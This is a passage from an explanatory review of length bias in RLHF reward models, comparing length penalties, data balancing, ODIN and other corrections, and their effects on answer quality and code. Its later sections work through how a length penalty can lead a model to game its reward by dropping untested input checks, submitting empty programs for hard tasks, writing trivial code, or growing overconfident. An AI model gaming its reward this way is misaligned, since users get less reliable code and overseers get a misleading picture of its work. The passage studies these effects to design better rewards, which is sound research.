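*L* is a target length, which was 250 tokens for Stack. An answer of 250 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 125 or 375 tokens scores 0.5. This formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The win rates come from a panel of LLM judges, which may favour length, but that can't fully explain the formula's results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. PPO also penalises a model for straying far from its original behaviour, and the researchers suspect that this led the model to write fuller descriptions instead of repeating itself. Some of the extra length may therefore have added substance.

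Stack is the closest of the three datasets to programming. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) describe its preferences as being "in the coding domain", whereas Singhal and colleagues describe it only as technical. Its labels come from upvotes, and the win rates come from LLM judges, so neither depends on whether any code works.

### Ways to take length out of the reward

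The simplest remedy is to adjust each reward by the answer's length. Singhal and colleagues used

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{N}\right)\sigma$$

where *N* is the longest answer they wanted and σ is the typical spread of the rewards. An answer of *N* tokens keeps its reward, one half as long gains half of σ, and a longer one loses. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed, because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the average answer shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred it to the ordinarily trained model's answer only 44% of the time.

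Another remedy is to balance the training data. Suppose the preferred answer is about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 300. After discarding 200 of the 500, a difference of about 20 tokens no longer predicts which answer was preferred. On Stack, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, partly because always picking the longer answer is right 59.6% of the time there. Yet the language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. A reward model that agrees less with the labels can therefore still train a language model these judges prefer. On RLCD, however, the reward model still strongly favoured longer answers after balancing, and the language model got worse.

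Singhal and colleagues also added training pairs to teach the reward model relevance. In each pair, an answer that people had rejected is labelled as better than an answer to a different question. On Stack, this raised the reward model's accuracy to 72.6% and cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to 0.37. Training the language model with this better reward model didn't shorten its answers, but the judges preferred them 58% of the time.

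ODIN, a method that Bu and colleagues describe and test, changes the reward model itself. A reward model ends in a *head*, a final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has one head for quality and one for length, and developers discard the length head before they train the language model. Bu and colleagues keep both heads and add a third, which reads the request and decides how much length should count:

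$$\text{score} = q(x, y) + w(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

Here *q* is the quality score for answer *y* to request *x*, ℓ is the length score, and *w* is the weight for that request. Training pushes the correlation between *q* and length towards zero. This adaptive correction can favour detail when a user asks for an explanation and ignore length when the user wants a fact. But *w* depends only on the request, so the quality head, not the length term, has to distinguish the check in the average function from the seven needless comments.

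Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, instead train reward models on counterfactual pairs of answers. They sort answers into five length bands, then write some pairs with the same content in different bands and others with different content in the same band. They look for preferences that flip when only the length changes, and retrain the reward model on selected pairs.

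Kim and colleagues report that the language models they trained showed less length bias and gave more concise answers. Some of their edits, such as removing details and rewriting figurative expressions literally, suit prose better than code.

### When the longer answer deserved to win

Bu and colleagues argue that balancing and ODIN overcorrect because they treat every request alike. They trained reward models on WebGPT and measured accuracy separately for pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. The table shows their failure rates as accuracies and adds the accuracy gap in percentage points.

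| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Accuracy gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 35.8% | 44.7 | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 55.7% | 62.8% | −7.1 | 59.1% |
| ODIN | 54.9% | 60.9% | −6.0 | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 69.5% | 53.4% | 16.1 | 63.2% |

Both uniform corrections nearly eliminated the gap, but they lost about 25 points of accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer. The language models trained with these corrections also did worse on requests from those pairs. GPT-4o preferred the balanced model's answer in 20% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 56%, with the rest tied. Against the ordinary model, ODIN won 26% and lost 40%, while the adaptive method won 40% and lost 30%. On the other requests, ODIN won more often than it lost.

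Bu and colleagues take this to mean that the corrections make the reward model worse on requests where users want detail. However, they sorted the requests by which answer people had preferred and did not examine what each request asked for. A reward model that stops favouring long answers will be right less often when people prefer the long answer. The three-to-four-point fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections removed something useful. Even that assumes the human labels were right, and some of the lost accuracy may have been agreement with people's own bias towards long answers.

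On Stack, the data closest to code, accuracy fell from 60.7% for the ordinary reward model to 54.2% with balancing, 54.4% with ODIN and 59.1% with the adaptive method. Bu and colleagues used Stack to test how well their reward models transferred to unfamiliar data, while Singhal and colleagues trained on it directly. Both teams found that balancing made reward models less accurate on Stack, but only Singhal and colleagues went on to train a language model on it, and that model improved.

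More training data may reduce length bias without this loss. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers. Early in training, accuracy was 82% when the preferred answer was longer and 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy stayed roughly stable when the preferred answer was longer and rose when it was shorter. The models had apparently learned to use length first and better cues later, so the researchers did not have to remove length from the reward.

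### Pressure on other features

A length penalty can also make a model less accurate and more confident, which measuring length alone wouldn't show. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the model expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the decline.

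A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Lamparth and colleagues call this shift from one flaw to another *reward bias substitution*. The experiment didn't involve code, but something similar could happen there. A model penalised for length might delete a comment about an untested assumption and keep a short claim that the program handles every case. Claims of that kind have been shown to sway LLM judges.

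Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction succeeded, went too far or shifted the bias elsewhere, because training leads the model to write different answers. Their example is an earlier method that fits a curve to reward and length and subtracts it. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, all four of the newer reward models now favoured shorter ones. In practice, a reward model chooses among answers to the same request, so the overall correlation was misleading.

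They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using it to select answers, and then measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.

Fein and colleagues, who found that some newer reward models penalise long correct answers, tested a correction that works in both directions. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. They then removed that component from each answer's activations before the model scored it:

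$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

where *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the length direction. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In one newer model that had penalised them, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

The correction had little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. This is encouraging because mathematics, like code, has answers that someone can check. But the length experiments used mathematics and general instructions, so they don't show whether the correction would preserve an input check in a program.

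### Tests on code

*WorldPM* includes tests on code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on smaller preference datasets, with or without first training them on the forum answers, and tested whether the reward models preferred correct programs to incorrect ones. For 72-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, forum training raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8% on tasks from MBPP-Plus and from 60.8% to 69.3% on the code section of RM-Bench. With a dataset of about 800,000 comparisons, the gains were only 0.1 and 1.3 points.

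These figures use a form of style control. The researchers combined each reward model's score with the answers' length and formatting, using whatever weights best predicted the labels. This gave every reward model the same opportunity to benefit from length, so a better result suggests that the model had learned something else about the programs. However, the figures compare reward models with and without forum training, so they don't measure what happens to code when developers remove the reward for length.

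*Beyond Passing Tests* reviews 628 studies and reruns ten techniques for improving code quality. With a single call, instructing the code-writing model to write good code increased the number of maintainability issues that code-checking tools found, for all four models tested. Complexity and LLM judges' scores hardly changed. When each technique could make 4, 8 or 16 calls, generating that many programs and using a ranker to choose the best usually matched or beat the quality instructions.

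The effect on correctness varied by benchmark. Almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ pass rate of the two models that were initially most often correct. The largest loss, 9.94 points, came from repeatedly revising code to satisfy a checking tool, even though the revisions had to pass the public tests. But on problems from contests held after the models' training data ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. The models had probably seen HumanEval+ problems in training, so much of the loss may be specific to that benchmark.

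These results can't show whether making code shorter makes it less correct, because asking for good code is different from asking for short code. According to the review, quality guidance reduced verbosity at the start of the *SlopCodeBench* projects but didn't slow its growth. A direct test would be to give a model the same tasks with and without a request for shorter code, then compare the programs on hidden tests and unusual inputs.

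Many studies of code quality don't report how a technique affects correctness. Among the techniques that improved their target, the review found that correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of cases and unreported in nearly three in ten. It also found that training on a single automatic measure of quality can backfire, with some models learning to produce trivial code. Such code gives a checking tool very little to flag, and it is also short, so a length penalty can create the same incentive.

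### What a penalty does to a two-line check

Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 for passing its tests and loses 0.001 for every token. The check for an empty list takes about 20 tokens, so it costs 0.02. If the check decides whether the program passes in a share *p* of the training tasks, including it changes the average reward by

$$p \times 1 - 20 \times 0.001 = p - 0.02$$

Training therefore favours dropping the empty-list check if fewer than 2% of tasks test for an empty list. If 15 of 1,000 tasks do, always including the check would gain 15 points of reward and lose 20 to the length penalty.

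A model may learn to keep the check when the request suggests a need for it, for example by mentioning that the sensor is sometimes offline. The 2% threshold then applies separately to each kind of request the model can tell apart. The model is most likely to drop the check when the request doesn't mention missing data, which is also when a user is least likely to notice that it's missing.

A length penalty can also train a model to submit empty programs for hard tasks. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point and a 200-token attempt loses 0.2 points for its length. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task, the attempt earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points on average. An empty program earns zero, so training favours it.

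Developers can prevent this by penalising only programs that pass. A failed attempt then scores zero whatever its length, and the attempt at the hard task scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 on average. But this rule protects only the behaviour the tests cover. The table shows this rule applied to the three averaging functions, with invented token counts. The added test checks that an empty list raises a ValueError.

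| Version | Tokens | Reward, ordinary readings only | Reward, with the empty-list test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Checked | 40 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Commented | 120 | 0.88 | 0 |

The penalty correctly ranks the commented version below the checked one in both cases. But without the empty-list test, it also ranks the brief version first, because the check incurs a 0.02 penalty and gains no points.

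GRPO can greatly magnify that small difference, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group with only the brief and checked versions, the rewards without the empty-list test are 0.98 and 0.96. Their mean is 0.97 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With the test, the advantages are −1 and +1. Including an untested check therefore counts against a program as much as omitting a required one, and training favours the check only if the tests require it in more than half of such groups. A smaller penalty doesn't help, because the division scales it back up.

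Real groups are larger, and other differences between the programs would usually weaken this effect. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which brings the threshold back to about 2%.

More thorough tests would protect more of the useful code, but tests can miss a lot of it. About a third of the blocks that Goel and colleagues could delete without failing a test contributed correct behaviour, and a length penalty on passing programs would reward a model for deleting all of them. The penalty would also reward deleting every comment, even the useful ones.

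A narrower penalty would apply only to code whose removal leaves the program's behaviour unchanged on a wide range of inputs. Comments and explanations would need to be judged separately, perhaps by a reward model that scores only maintainability.
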